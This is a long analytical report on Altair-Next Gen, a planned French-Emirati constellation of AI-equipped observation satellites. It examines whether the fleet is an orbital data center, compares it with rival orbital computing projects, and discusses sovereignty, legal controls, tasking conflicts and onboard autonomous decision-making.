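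Under the strict definition, a data center provides pooled, general-purpose computing and also handles data from Earth. "Pooled" means the operator can run one job on many computers or move a job between them. "General-purpose" means customers can run whatever programs they like.

Altair-Next Gen will meet the loose definition if the partners build what they have announced. Customers would pick models from several providers and run them on shared satellites, and Loft already rents out computers in orbit through its virtual missions. The constellation would qualify even though each computer is small. Telecom companies put a few servers in a cabinet near a phone mast to avoid sending data a long way for analysis, and they call this an edge data center. A computer next to a satellite's camera also analyzes data close to where it is collected.

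Customers would choose and run their own software on shared machines, which is all the loose definition of a data center requires. The constellation would meet that definition even though the partners are selling observation rather than computing. A coast guard would pay to observe a bay, and use of the processor would be included. If a satellite's sensors failed, few customers would pay for the processor alone, since they can rent a much faster one on the ground for a few dollars an hour.

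There is also a case that the constellation meets the strict definition. An NVIDIA GPU can run almost any program, and each relay terminal has its own network address, so an operator could in principle send a job to any satellite in the fleet. Some data from the ground would be useful on board, such as a list of ships broadcasting their positions, which a detector could compare with the ships it detects. Other companies' satellites might also send images for analysis.

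The case for calling the constellation a data center fails for bulk data. Suppose the coast guard has a video camera on a harbor wall and wants to analyze the recording in orbit. High-definition video takes about 4 megabits per second. At the 1 megabit per second assumed earlier for the uplink, uploading one hour of video would take four hours of contact, or 24 ten-minute passes. With one pass per orbit, the upload would take about 38 hours, while a cheap computer in the harbor office could analyze the video as it arrives. The fleet's computers also can't share work if the only link between them is a relay suited to text messages.

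Altair-Next Gen is therefore an orbital data center only in a loose sense. PCWPlus' *Egymilliárd dollárból épülhet AI-adatközpont az űrben 50 műholddal*, a Hungarian report on the program, uses "AI data center" in its headline but reaches much the same conclusion. It describes fifty connected computing units that mainly process the fleet's own sensor data, not a general replacement for cloud services on the ground.

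### How much computing fifty satellites have

Operators usually measure the size of a data center by the electric power its computers can draw. The partners have not published this figure for Altair. At an assumed 500 watts per satellite, fifty satellites would have 25 kilowatts for computing. The assumption is generous, because a few hundred watts probably has to power each satellite's sensors and radios as well as its computers.

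The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* that Colossus 2, the largest operating in September, had a capacity of 946 megawatts, about 38,000 times the estimate for the Altair fleet. If each Altair satellite instead carries one computer like YAM-9's, which draws at most about 60 watts, the fleet's computers draw at most about 3 kilowatts, and Colossus 2 has more than 300,000 times that capacity.

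NVIDIA rates the Jetson AGX Orin, the computer on YAM-9, at up to 275 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common chip in ground data centers since 2022, is eleven to fourteen times as fast by the same measure, depending on the version. Fifty Orins would match about four H100s. Orbitworks may well choose a newer chip that is several times faster, but the fleet would still have less computing power than a single modern server rack.

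The cost per kilowatt is even further from that of a data center. If the program's $1 billion buys 25 kilowatts, each kilowatt costs $40 million. A large AI data center on the ground costs very roughly $40,000 per kilowatt including chips, a thousandth as much. No investor would pay that much for computing alone. Most of the billion would go into satellites, sensors and launches.

### Power and cooling in orbit

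Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Good solar cells for space convert about 30% of it, or 400 watts. Gaps between the cells, heat, aging and conversion losses reduce that to perhaps 300 watts per square meter of panel.

To keep a 500-watt computer running through up to 36 minutes of shadow per orbit, the panels have to generate about 800 watts in sunlight, plus a little more for battery losses. That takes about 2.7 square meters of panel for the computer alone.

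Orbital data centers can avoid most of this shadow by using a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the satellite in sunlight almost all the time. But the ground below is always near sunrise or sunset, and the dim light and long shadows make the orbit a poor one for ordinary cameras. Radar doesn't need daylight, so Altair-Next Gen's radar satellites could use a dawn-dusk orbit and have nearly constant power. Its optical satellites need better light on the ground, so they have to use orbits with more time in shadow.

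Cooling is harder. Newsweek lists "easy thermal management" among the advantages of space, which is misleading, since a satellite's heat can leave only through its radiators. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount they emit:

power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvin, and emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. At 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius), a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 413 watts per square meter. A flat panel that radiates from both faces emits 827 watts per square meter of panel. Radiating one megawatt therefore takes about 1,200 square meters of panel, nearly the area of three basketball courts. The actual area required is larger because sunlight and warmth from the Earth heat the panel.

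A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because the heat it emits per square meter rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 350 kelvin, radiating one megawatt takes only about 650 square meters. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and hotter chips fail sooner.

| System | Computing power | Solar panels in constant sunlight | Two-sided radiator at 300 kelvin |
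|---|---|---|---|
| One Altair satellite (assumed) | 500 watts | 1.7 m² | 0.6 m² |
| All fifty | 25 kilowatts | 83 m² | 30 m² |
| A 72-GPU rack | 120 kilowatts | 400 m² | 145 m² |
| A one-megawatt station | 1 megawatt | 3,300 m² | 1,200 m² |
| Colossus 2, if it were in orbit | 946 megawatts | 3.2 km² | 1.1 km² |

The fleet can manage its heat because the heat is spread over fifty satellites, each of which needs a radiator smaller than a door. Cooling even a single 72-GPU rack in orbit would be a serious problem. It would need a larger cooling system than the main one on the International Space Station, which sheds about 70 kilowatts.

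*Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reported on December 1 that NVIDIA had redesigned its newest computing platform for orbit. The new version, Kyber Galaxy, holds 72 GPUs, as many as a rack on the ground, in a box that NVIDIA wants to make a third as heavy and a third as large, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). The 120 kilowatts in the table is what NVIDIA's earlier 72-GPU racks draw, and the new one may need more. Shrinking the box does not shrink the radiator, whose size depends only on the heat and the temperature.

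### The projects that aim at the strict definition

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed the company to launch up to a million data center satellites under the name Starmind. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC called this the first US authorization of its kind and put off a decision on part of the application. The FCC (2026) noted in February that SpaceX had described the system as a first step toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power.

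The satellites would connect by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which was built for heavy traffic and could carry data to them from the ground. Altair-Next Gen has announced nothing comparable. However, the license is not evidence that Starmind will work. To keep it, SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The company has about 11,000 satellites in total in orbit today. It may try its first large orbital computer well before the 2033 deadline, since EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 2027 as the launch date for Kyber Galaxy.

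Google is moving more slowly with Project Suncatcher. In *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, Beals (2026) announced the launch of a test satellite that Google built with the imaging company Planet. The satellite is about the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It carries four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and lifted off from California on October 1, within a day of Altair-1. It is meant to test how the chips cope with the launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

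The two October satellites carry similar amounts of hardware but lead to very different systems. Google's published design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of a central point, close enough for very fast laser links that would let them share one large job, as the servers in a building do. Altair's operators have to spread their satellites around the globe, because fifty cameras over the same area would be nearly useless. That spacing makes the fleet poorly suited to pooled computing.

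In 2025, the American startup Starcloud ran a language model in orbit on a small satellite with a single H100, a chip rated at more than ten times the speed of an AGX Orin. The company has proposed a five-gigawatt station with solar and cooling panels about four kilometers on each side. That works out to about 310 watts per square meter, close to the estimate above, so the design is at least consistent with the physics, though nothing that large has been assembled in orbit.

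China has a working cluster. In May 2025 the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space launched the first twelve satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which is planned to grow to about 2,800. Lasers link the twelve satellites, and the developers say they can together perform five quadrillion operations per second. Like Altair, the constellation is supposed to process data that satellites collect, but its fast links bring it closer to pooled computing. Newsweek reports that state media have also announced an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. A policy brief covered in Euronews' *China's lead in orbital data centres risks leaving Europe behind* (2026) warned in August that China was racing ahead while Europe was still debating the concept.

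On December 3, Euronews' *Is space the next home for Europe's data centres?* (2026) reported that the American network company Cisco and Thales Alenia Space, whose engineers ran the wildfire tests described earlier, plan to design an orbital computing system for Europe and connect it to networks on Earth. Cisco would contribute its experience with networks and security, and Thales Alenia Space its experience in building spacecraft, according to Evertiq's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space to design Europe’s orbital computing infrastructure* (2026). NeoTeo's *Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan orbital computing* (2026) gives 2030 for a first capability and the early 2030s for full operation.

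Cisco and Thales Alenia Space want to build "Europe's first space computing infrastructure", according to Telecompaper's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space target European orbital data centres by early 2030s*. Altair-Next Gen, which a French company will hold, could be first by several years under the loose definition. Under the strict one, the Cisco plan has the better claim because it would connect to networks on the ground.

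| Project | Planned size | Main purpose | In orbit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altair-Next Gen | 50 satellites | Analyzing its own sensor data | Altair-1 |
| Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 satellites | AI computing for users on Earth | None reported |
| Suncatcher | Clusters of about 81 satellites | Large AI workloads | One prototype with four TPUs |
| Starcloud | Up to 5 gigawatts | AI computing for users on Earth | At least one test satellite |
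| Three-Body | About 2,800 satellites | Processing data from satellites | At least 12 satellites |
| Cisco and Thales Alenia Space | Still in design | Computing connected to ground networks | None |

### The "world's largest" claim

Hoban called Altair-Next Gen the "World's Largest AI Infrastructure in Space" in the headline of the partners' release, and the largest AI "satellite infrastructure" in the text. The release gives no measure of size. The claim is wrong as a description of what is in orbit now and very doubtful as a description of what the partners plan.

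Altair has one satellite in orbit, and the Three-Body constellation has at least twelve. The Canadian company Kepler Communications already operates more GPUs in space than anyone else. Altair's planned fifty satellites are far fewer than the 2,800 and one million in other announced plans.

The partners' plan looks strongest when their finished fleet is compared with what others have flown so far. Fifty AGX Orins would have a combined rating of almost 14 quadrillion operations per second, nearly three times the figure for the first twelve Chinese satellites. The comparison is rough because such ratings depend on the precision of the numbers in each calculation. But the partners need until about 2031 to complete the fleet, and the Chinese developers could pass it by launching two or three more batches of the same size. One Kyber Galaxy would also pass it, since each of its 72 GPUs is faster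 than an H100.

The partners might be able to defend the narrower claim that Altair-Next Gen could become the largest fleet of observation satellites on which outside customers choose and run their own AI models. Satellogic already has about as many satellites, and Planet has more, but neither is known for offering a store for such models.

### Why anyone would move ground computing to orbit

The first argument for orbital data centers is that solar panels can collect more energy in space. Over a year, a panel in constant sunlight receives about five times as much energy as one lying flat in a sunny desert, and roughly ten times as much as one in northern France. Night and bad weather don't interrupt the power supply, and the data center needs no land or cooling water and doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. SpaceX made this case in its application, citing limits on power, land and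 cooling for AI on the ground.

Whether the sunlight is worth the trip depends mostly on the price of launching. The cost of launch for each kilowatt-hour of computing is:

launch price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt ÷ hours of operation

Suppose a satellite designed only for computing weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, which is optimistic, and runs for five years, or 43,800 hours. At about $4,000 per kilogram, roughly what a customer pays for a full Falcon 9 rocket, launch alone adds 91 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheap electricity on the ground costs about 4 cents. The launch price would have to fall to $175 per kilogram to match that, even without counting the cost of the satellite. The Suncatcher team estimated a similar threshold, about $200 per kilogram, when it introduced the project in 2025.

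*Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reports that Starcloud has assumed launch prices as low as $30 per kilogram, though its chief executive cited $500 in March. Launch costs less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at $30 and about 11 cents at $500. The launch price a company assumes can therefore be enough to make orbit look cheap or expensive.

Electricity is also a small part of what AI computing costs. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of servers for five years takes about $1,750 of electricity, while the servers cost about $25,000. Free power would save less than a tenth of the total. Orbit makes more sense as a way around power shortages than as a way to save money. A company that can't get a grid connection for years might pay extra for computers that don't need one.

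It would have to pay a good deal extra. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, in which computing in orbit costs from one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application, but others built the models, and the results are consistent with the simple calculation above.

Rockets are the other constraint. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year and has told investors that this will take thousands of launches annually. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year for Starship, the company's largest rocket, which has reached orbit twice. Even if 2,000 launches were enough to deliver 100 gigawatts, 145 would deliver only about seven. That would still add more than seven times the capacity of Colossus 2 every year, so achieving a small fraction of SpaceX's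 goal would transform the industry if the satellites worked. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, which seems the safer forecast for the next few years.

### Which objections apply to Altair-Next Gen

Launch cost, the main objection to moving ground computing into orbit, hardly affects Altair-Next Gen because each satellite has to go up anyway to carry the sensors. If the computer and its share of the panels, batteries and radiator add 20 kg, launching them costs about $140,000 at $7,000 per kilogram, a typical price for a small satellite on a shared rocket. That is less than 1% of the roughly $20 million per satellite in the program's budget.

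The comparison with cheap computing on the ground also changes when the data starts out in orbit. Under the earlier assumptions, a satellite's computer could analyze about 800 scenes per orbit. Sending all of them to the ground would take 14 hours of contact for every 95-minute orbit. A ground server can't analyze images it doesn't receive, even though it may be a thousand times cheaper. Starmind has the reverse problem, since most of its work would have to be sent up to the satellites before they could start.

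Failed chips are harder to replace in both Altair and an orbital data center than in a building, where a technician can do it in minutes. If an orbital data center loses 5% of its chips each year and nobody can replace them, 77% are left after five years, though the owner has paid to launch them all. Altair loses less from each failure. A satellite whose AI computer dies can probably still take images and send them down for analysis, as conventional satellites do, and the other forty-nine keep working. Customers who need fast alerts would wait longer.

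Aging processors are a bigger problem for Altair than the partners' talk of "frontier AI" suggests. Ground operators replace their AI chips about every five years because newer ones do far more work for the same power. An Altair satellite that launches in 2027 and lasts eight years will still use its original processor in 2035. This matters little for a ship detector, since the camera will not get any sharper and a detector that works in 2027 should still work later. It matters a lot for the store, because developers will keep releasing vision-language models, and the best of them may need more memory than the older satellites have. The newest models could end up running only on the newest satellites.

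Debris is mainly a concern for giant constellations. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted by Newsweek, warned that at SpaceX's scale even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1% of a million satellites failed, 10,000 would be dead. The same rate in a fleet of fifty would mean one dead satellite at most, and at 500 km atmospheric drag would normally bring it down within several years.

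Altair's operators have more to fear from neighboring satellites. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 km but wants a final plan before the company uses the four higher bands, which start at 686 km. The part of Starmind that SpaceX can build first is therefore the closest to Altair. Its lowest band begins at 500 km, the altitude planned for the first Altair satellites. Each close approach could force an Altair satellite to use fuel on a maneuver and perhaps miss the images it was about to take.

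## Who controls a French-Emirati constellation

The people who can order an Altair satellite to move out of another satellite's way can also decide what it photographs. Who holds that control matters to both France and the UAE, and the partners have promised sovereignty to each country. Hoban wrote that the fleet would serve its customers' "sovereign needs". Loft Orbital promised the French state "sovereign access" through the first ten satellites, and BlackSky's business strategy includes advancing "sovereign space capabilities".

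A sovereign capability is a system that a state can use and direct without another state's permission. Sovereign access is weaker, because it lasts only as long as the owner and the operator honor the contract. At a parliamentary hearing in April, Eva Portier, who is responsible for space at France's defense procurement agency, argued that a military can act independently only if it can decide independently, and that this requires independent equipment and industry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

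It is easier to check for a sovereign capability one part at a time:

| Part | A state has it if | In Altair-Next Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Its own investors can outvote the others | A French company will hold the satellites; its shareholders are undisclosed |
| Money | It could pay for the fleet alone | Probably mostly Emirati |
| Manufacture | It can build replacements without foreign approval | Abu Dhabi, with European and American technology |
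| Launch | It has its own rocket and launch site | SpaceX for Altair-1; MaiaSpace preferred later |
| Operation | Its own staff send the commands | Abu Dhabi, with Loft's help |
| Tasking priority | Its requests come first | No public rule |
| Data | Nobody else can read its images | A French ground system for French institutions; otherwise undisclosed |
| Models | It can run and change them without the developer | Mistral and others, on undisclosed terms |
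| Power to switch off | Nobody else can stop the service | Several companies and governments probably could |

Neither country has all nine. The UAE is in a stronger position day to day because it has the factory, the control room and most of the money. France has the holding company, the best-known AI developer and, if Maia flies, the rocket.

### The owner and the operator

The partners have not published the French company's name or shareholders. Its location determines which country's company law applies, but its shareholders choose who runs it. If Emirati investors provide most of the capital, they would normally get most of the votes. The French state could ask for a golden share like the one it holds in the defense company Thales, which would let it veto certain decisions, but nobody has announced one for Altair-Next Gen.

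Marlan Space owns most of Orbitworks, the manufacturer, according to *Loft Orbital forms joint venture with UAE-based firm to scale satellite production* (2024). The ruling family's Royal Group controls IHC, Marlan's prospective parent, and IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the UAE's national security adviser, as Martin noted. The satellites' operator will therefore be a private company with very close ties to the Emirati state.

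Those ties matter because the partners plan to run the satellites from the Abu Dhabi site. Operators normally encrypt their commands, so only someone with the keys can point a camera or shut down a computer. Even if the French company owned all fifty satellites, it could not steer them without its own keys and control room. Loft is contributing its experience in running constellations and may well keep some ability to send commands. The partners have not explained how the two companies will divide this work.

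The investors' power would take longer to have an effect. The fleet will need regular replacement satellites from the mid-2030s, and a main investor could end the program by declining to pay for them.

Sources disagree on Loft's nationality. Sommazi, writing for a Toulouse business site, calls it a Toulouse company and says it has about a hundred employees there. Payload's *Loft Orbital Harnesses Desert Power with UAE Sat Venture* calls it American. Its US ties have legal consequences. Loft's chief operating officer told Payload in 2024 that the company was applying for US export licenses to ship satellite parts to Abu Dhabi.

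### Where the United States can say no

The US is not a partner in the program, but it has more ways to interfere than any European government except France.

US export rules cover most satellite parts. A company generally needs a license to send them to the UAE, while close allies such as France qualify for more exceptions. The rules can still apply after the parts are delivered. If controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of the value of a satellite built in Abu Dhabi, Orbitworks may need American permission to ship it to a buyer in another country.

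Mohib accepted this dependence deliberately. He told Martin that Orbitworks chose American over Chinese suppliers because using Chinese ones would make it harder to sell to US and European customers. The choice makes commercial sense, but the UAE's "national capability", as Mohib called it in Paris, depends on continued American goodwill.

US export rules are probably less of an obstacle for the AI chips than one might expect for NVIDIA hardware. Since 2023, US rules on advanced chips have used a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. NVIDIA's published speed for the AGX Orin, the computer on YAM-9, assumes a shortcut that doubles the figure. Without it, the Orin scores about 1,100 (138 × 8), while an H100 scores nearly 16,000. US limits on AI chips for the Gulf are therefore aimed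 at ground data centers, and a chip like the Orin falls well below them. The finished computer could still need a license as a satellite part.

Although the US government cannot take back chips that are already in orbit, it can refuse to license more. Because the satellites need constant replacement, a refusal would start to harm the constellation within a few years.

US companies, and anyone who operates from the US, need a separate license from the Commerce Department to run a private observation satellite. In a crisis, the department can order many of these operators to stop photographing an area or hold back images of it. Operators whose images are no better than those available from foreign companies face fewer restrictions. BlackSky needs a license for any satellite it operates, but if it only sells satellites to the French company, the export rules matter more. Loft could also need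 a license, depending on how much of the operating it does.

Ukraine experienced an American cutoff in March 2025. The US government suspended the country's access to commercial satellite images that it had been supplying through an American government program, even though the satellites were still working.

Altair-Next Gen could similarly lose its speed if the US government cut off the Viasat relay that will probably carry its alerts. Adding a second relay provider from another country would be a fairly cheap precaution.

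The country that hosts a launch also has some control over what is launched. The US Federal Aviation Administration reviews foreign payloads before they are launched from the United States, as Altair-1 was. New Zealand has a similar rule. *Permitting Decision Summary 26 x Global Gen-3*, from the country's business ministry (MBIE), records that the Minister for Space approved each of 26 satellites for BlackSky's own constellation. BlackSky would need the same approval for any Altair-Next Gen satellites it launches from New Zealand.

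### French, Emirati and European law

Under the 2008 French space operations act, a company headquartered in France needs government authorization to have a satellite launched, even from another country, or to control one in orbit. CNES checks the technical side, and the government can refuse if the operation would endanger national defense or breach France's international commitments. The strongest legal argument for putting the satellites under a French company is that the French state would then have a say in each launch the company orders. If Orbitworks orders the launches and controls the satellites from Abu Dhabi, France has much less to authorize.

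The same act regulates observation data. A company in France that programs an observation satellite, or receives its data directly from space, must notify the government in advance if the images are detailed enough. Altair's camera, which can resolve details smaller than a meter, should easily meet that test. The government can then restrict the activity to protect defense, foreign policy or international commitments. But the rule depends more on where the satellite is controlled than on where its owner is based, and an Emirati operator who sends commands from Abu Dhabi and receives the images there does neither in France.

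The UAE Space Agency licenses operators in the country under the UAE's own space law, so it is the obvious authority for the Abu Dhabi site. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. The partners have not said whether France or the UAE will register the fifty satellites.

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. As drafted, it would apply from 2030 and set common rules on collision avoidance, cybersecurity and environmental impact for the French company and for foreign operators that sell space services in the EU, including Orbitworks. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. It would make the constellation safer but would not determine which customer's request comes first.

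| Rule | Who it applies to here | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| French space operations act | The French company, for satellites it has launched or controls; MaiaSpace | Refuse a launch or set conditions |
| French observation data rules | Anyone in France who programs the satellites or receives their data directly | Restrict imaging or distribution |
| Emirati space law | Orbitworks | License or stop operations |
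| US export controls | Loft, BlackSky and other suppliers; Orbitworks if it resells their parts | Refuse parts or resale |
| US observation license | BlackSky and possibly Loft, for satellites they operate | Limit imaging in a crisis |
| US payload review | Satellites that launch from the US | Block a launch |
| Proposed EU Space Act | The French company; Orbitworks if it sells in the EU | Nothing yet |

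France can also use export controls. European rules on "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and military uses, require a license to export many satellite parts, and the Longbow platform is based on an Airbus design. France could therefore slow the Abu Dhabi factory much as the US could, at least for parts that come from France.

### What "Europe" means beyond France

The named European companies, Mistral and MaiaSpace, are both French, as is the only named European customer. No EU body is among the announced partners, investors or customers. The European partners still to be named could broaden participation beyond France.

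The satellite platform may be the most European part of the program. ESA helped pay to adapt it, and Airbus (2022) acknowledged earlier public support for the design it comes from. But ESA is separate from the EU, with its own treaty and budget, and its members include non-EU countries such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland. ESA's support for the platform doesn't make it a partner in Altair-Next Gen.

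According to the partners' statement, as Gulf Industry printed it, most of BlackSky's supply chain is in Europe. This is good for European suppliers, but BlackSky is still an American company subject to American law.

The summit had the same French emphasis. *A review of the Paris space summit* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, found that the summit presented European positions while stressing that member states, not the Commission, lead in strategic matters. It used the Altair agreement as its example of the summit's "showcase effect". A second Il Foglio article, *Europe's quest for autonomy in space* (2026), reported much talk of sovereignty but little of unity, and warned that Europeans could end up divided. "A French-Emirati program with European ambitions" would describe the plan more fairly than "Europe and the UAE".

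### When both governments want the same satellite

Suppose that in the same hour, the French navy wants an image of a tanker near the Strait of Hormuz and the Emirati coast guard wants one of a harbor 300 km away. With the 45-degree tilt assumed earlier, a satellite has about two minutes to observe each place. If it can swing its camera from one to the other in half a minute, it can usually photograph both.

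The requests conflict if one customer wants a long strip of images or needs the satellite to follow a moving ship. With fifty suitable satellites, one would pass within reach two or three times in an average hour, so the losing customer could wait for the next pass. With only ten, as in a small radar group, there would be about one pass every two hours, and one customer would miss out.

No public rule establishes which of the two governments has priority. Neither the Paris statement nor Loft's announcement of the CNES contract includes one, though the contract itself may.

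Military users had priority on part of the daily capacity of France's two Pléiades satellites, launched in 2011 and 2012, and Airbus sold the rest. Altair-Next Gen could reserve a share for each government in the same way, with an exception for emergencies such as a domestic disaster. Selling each disputed pass to the highest bidder would be simpler, but defense ministries would not consider that sovereign control.

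Disputes are harder to resolve when one government objects to what the other is watching. Sudan is a realistic example. In 2024 a UN expert panel said there were credible accusations that the UAE had sent weapons to one side in the civil war there, which the UAE denies. If Abu Dhabi asked for daily images of a besieged Sudanese city, France might want to refuse, and could cite its international commitments, a valid ground under French law. Whether it could enforce the refusal depends on who sends commands to the satellites and from where. An order from Paris to the French holding company might not reach the control room in time, or at all.

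The UAE would have an easier time in the opposite case. If French officials wanted to watch a port that Emirati companies use, the operators in Abu Dhabi could refuse. They could also claim that the satellite was busy or had a technical fault, and the officials would have trouble proving otherwise.

The operator also sees every request. The French ground system is meant to give French institutions control over the data chain, which should protect images once they arrive. It does less to protect requests, because someone has to turn them into commands. A French ministry might not mind Abu Dhabi knowing that it is watching for wildfires in Provence, but it might object if it were watching an Emirati ally.

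One solution is to give each government its own encrypted channel to the satellites. The onboard computer would accept commands from either government up to an agreed quota and send the images back encrypted with that government's key. Each could then task the fleet without asking or telling the other. The partners have not announced such an arrangement, and it would limit the operator's ability to combine requests efficiently.

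In practice, the two governments may rarely disagree this sharply. France has had a military base in Abu Dhabi since 2009, and both countries want to keep the Gulf's shipping lanes open. A good relationship is a reasonable basis for buying a service, but it doesn't provide sovereignty, which is meant to keep the service available even when relations turn bad.

### Sharing or owning

The best argument for sharing is that it gives both France and the UAE better service. If they split the fifty satellites into two separate fleets, each would pay the same but wait twice as long between passes.

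Cost supports the same conclusion. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France orders military Earth-observation satellites for more than €1.5 billion*, reported that France ordered two military observation satellites from Airbus and Thales Alenia Space on November 10 for more than €1.5 billion ($1.7 billion). The same sum would buy roughly 85 Altair satellites at about $20 million each. The military satellites should take far sharper images, so neither type can replace the other, but no country would buy fifty military satellites at that price to watch for ships.

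Sharing may also be faster, because Altair-1 is already in orbit, while France's first sovereign radar satellite is due to begin service in early 2029. The partners also bring each other customers. Orbitworks gains credibility from a French government client, and Loft gets a factory and investors it did not find in France.

The case for owning satellites is that a state that uses someone else's could lose access during a crisis if the owner has other plans for them. Portier told the deputies that France's own satellites let it judge a situation without relying on foreign information. The *National space strategy 2025-2040* makes the operational autonomy of sovereign space assets one of France's strategic objectives.

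France's recent orders suggest that it takes this argument seriously. Two days after the signing in Paris, it formally awarded Airbus and the French company Unseenlabs a contract for Cassiopée, a set of satellites that will listen for radar and telecom signals, according to Boero (2026), in *Airbus et Unseenlabs vont construire les satellites qui surveilleront le monde*. Loft is also working on a sovereign French system, under the DESIR radar program. Thales Alenia Space and Tekever France are designing its radar so that the technology and intellectual property stay under French control, according to Loft Orbital's *Loft Selected as a Prime Contractor for France’s First Space-Based Radar Imaging* (2026). For Altair-Next Gen, by contrast, Mohib promised in Paris that the intellectual property and engineering skills would stay in the UAE.

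Portier described the French approach as a state-owned core supplemented by private services. Altair fits well among the private services. France can accept a foreign control room for wildfires and routine ship tracking because it keeps its own satellites for the decisions it must make alone. A smaller European country without its own satellites would take a bigger risk by relying on Altair.

That country might do better with a system that several European governments own together. CSO, France's current family of military imaging satellites, already has eight partner countries, and France receives radar images from Germany and Italy in return. The European Commission is also planning an observation service for governments. EU ownership would remove the Emirati veto, but it would add difficult negotiations among 27 members. Germany, for example, is developing its own secure communications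 constellation alongside the EU's Iris² program, according to Il Foglio's review, and officials are now trying to make the two work together.

### What the UAE gets from it

According to SpaceNews, Marlan and Loft formed Orbitworks after the Emirati government sought to buy a sovereign constellation. France had already supplied the UAE's Falcon Eye 2 military imaging satellite, which launched in 2020. Mohib described the new aim as turning the UAE "from a buyer to a seller of satellite services".

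Like France, the UAE government is not relying on Altair alone. EnterpriseAM reported that two other Emirati companies, Space42 and Fada, had agreed to plan a joint venture for what they called the country's first sovereign observation system. It would also carry several kinds of sensors and serve government and commercial customers.

Investment in Europe is part of a wider Emirati strategy. On September 10, the day after the Paris signing, the UAE and Germany announced €40 billion of planned Emirati investment in Germany, including about a gigawatt of data centers. According to Stan (2026), in *UAE plans €40bn Germany investment, including data centres*, they also agreed to explore "data embassies", which are servers abroad that remain under the owner country's law. The satellites and the data centers could both strengthen the UAE's position in European technology, though neither government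 linked them.

Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the UAE wants to replace one giant AI campus near Abu Dhabi with smaller, protected sites, some of them underground. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named the planned campus as a target. Stan does not connect the attacks or the new plan to satellites, so the article is not evidence that the threat from Iran explains putting computers in orbit.

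The timing also doesn't fit, since Orbitworks was already building the first Altair satellites before the attacks, and the fleet will have far too little computing power to back up a data center. The constellation faces the same danger, because its factory and control room are both in Abu Dhabi. If a missile hit the site, the satellites would stay in orbit, but somebody elsewhere would need the keys to operate them. Loft's site in Toulouse would be a natural backup, and giving it a full set of keys would also give France much of the control it now lacks.

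## Alerts without images: errors, human checks and military use

A government that tasks an Altair satellite may get back only a short message. The partners promised in Paris that the satellites will "transmit the event, not the raw imagery" and will "think, act" on what they observe, as Hoban put it. A coast guard that receives only a position, a time and the word "ship" has to trust the model when deciding whether to send a boat, because it has no picture to check.

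### What "agentic" means

The release also promises "agentic AI in space". Agentic software pursues a goal through several steps and chooses at least some of them itself. On an observation satellite, that covers very different amounts of freedom:

| What the software does on its own | Example | Demonstrated in orbit | Altair-Next Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an object | Reports a ship in a bay | Yes, on several satellites | Announced |
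| Chooses its satellite's next observation | Skips a cloudy scene | Yes, by NASA | Announced |
| Directs another satellite | Has a camera check a radio signal | NASA tests planned for 2026 to 2028 | Described by Loft |
| Triggers an action on the ground | Launches a drone toward a ship | No public demonstration | Not announced |

The best public example of a satellite choosing its own observation is a July 2025 test on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-size satellite that Open Cosmos built. In the test, which NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes, the satellite tilted forward 40 to 50 degrees and photographed the ground ahead. A model marked the clouds, planning software picked a clear spot, and the satellite tilted back to photograph it. The whole process took 60 to 90 seconds, without human involvement. NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite had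 already rescheduled its own later images in the 2000s after detecting eruptions, so the advance was choosing and photographing a target within a single pass.

The 2025 test only avoided clouds, so a mistake would have lost one picture. The searches for storms and fires were still to come. Directing another satellite is harder, and Paul Lasserre, who manages Loft's AI business, acknowledged in Kratos' *4 takeaways the path forward for AI in space* that coordination between satellites "was not really a thing" until recently.

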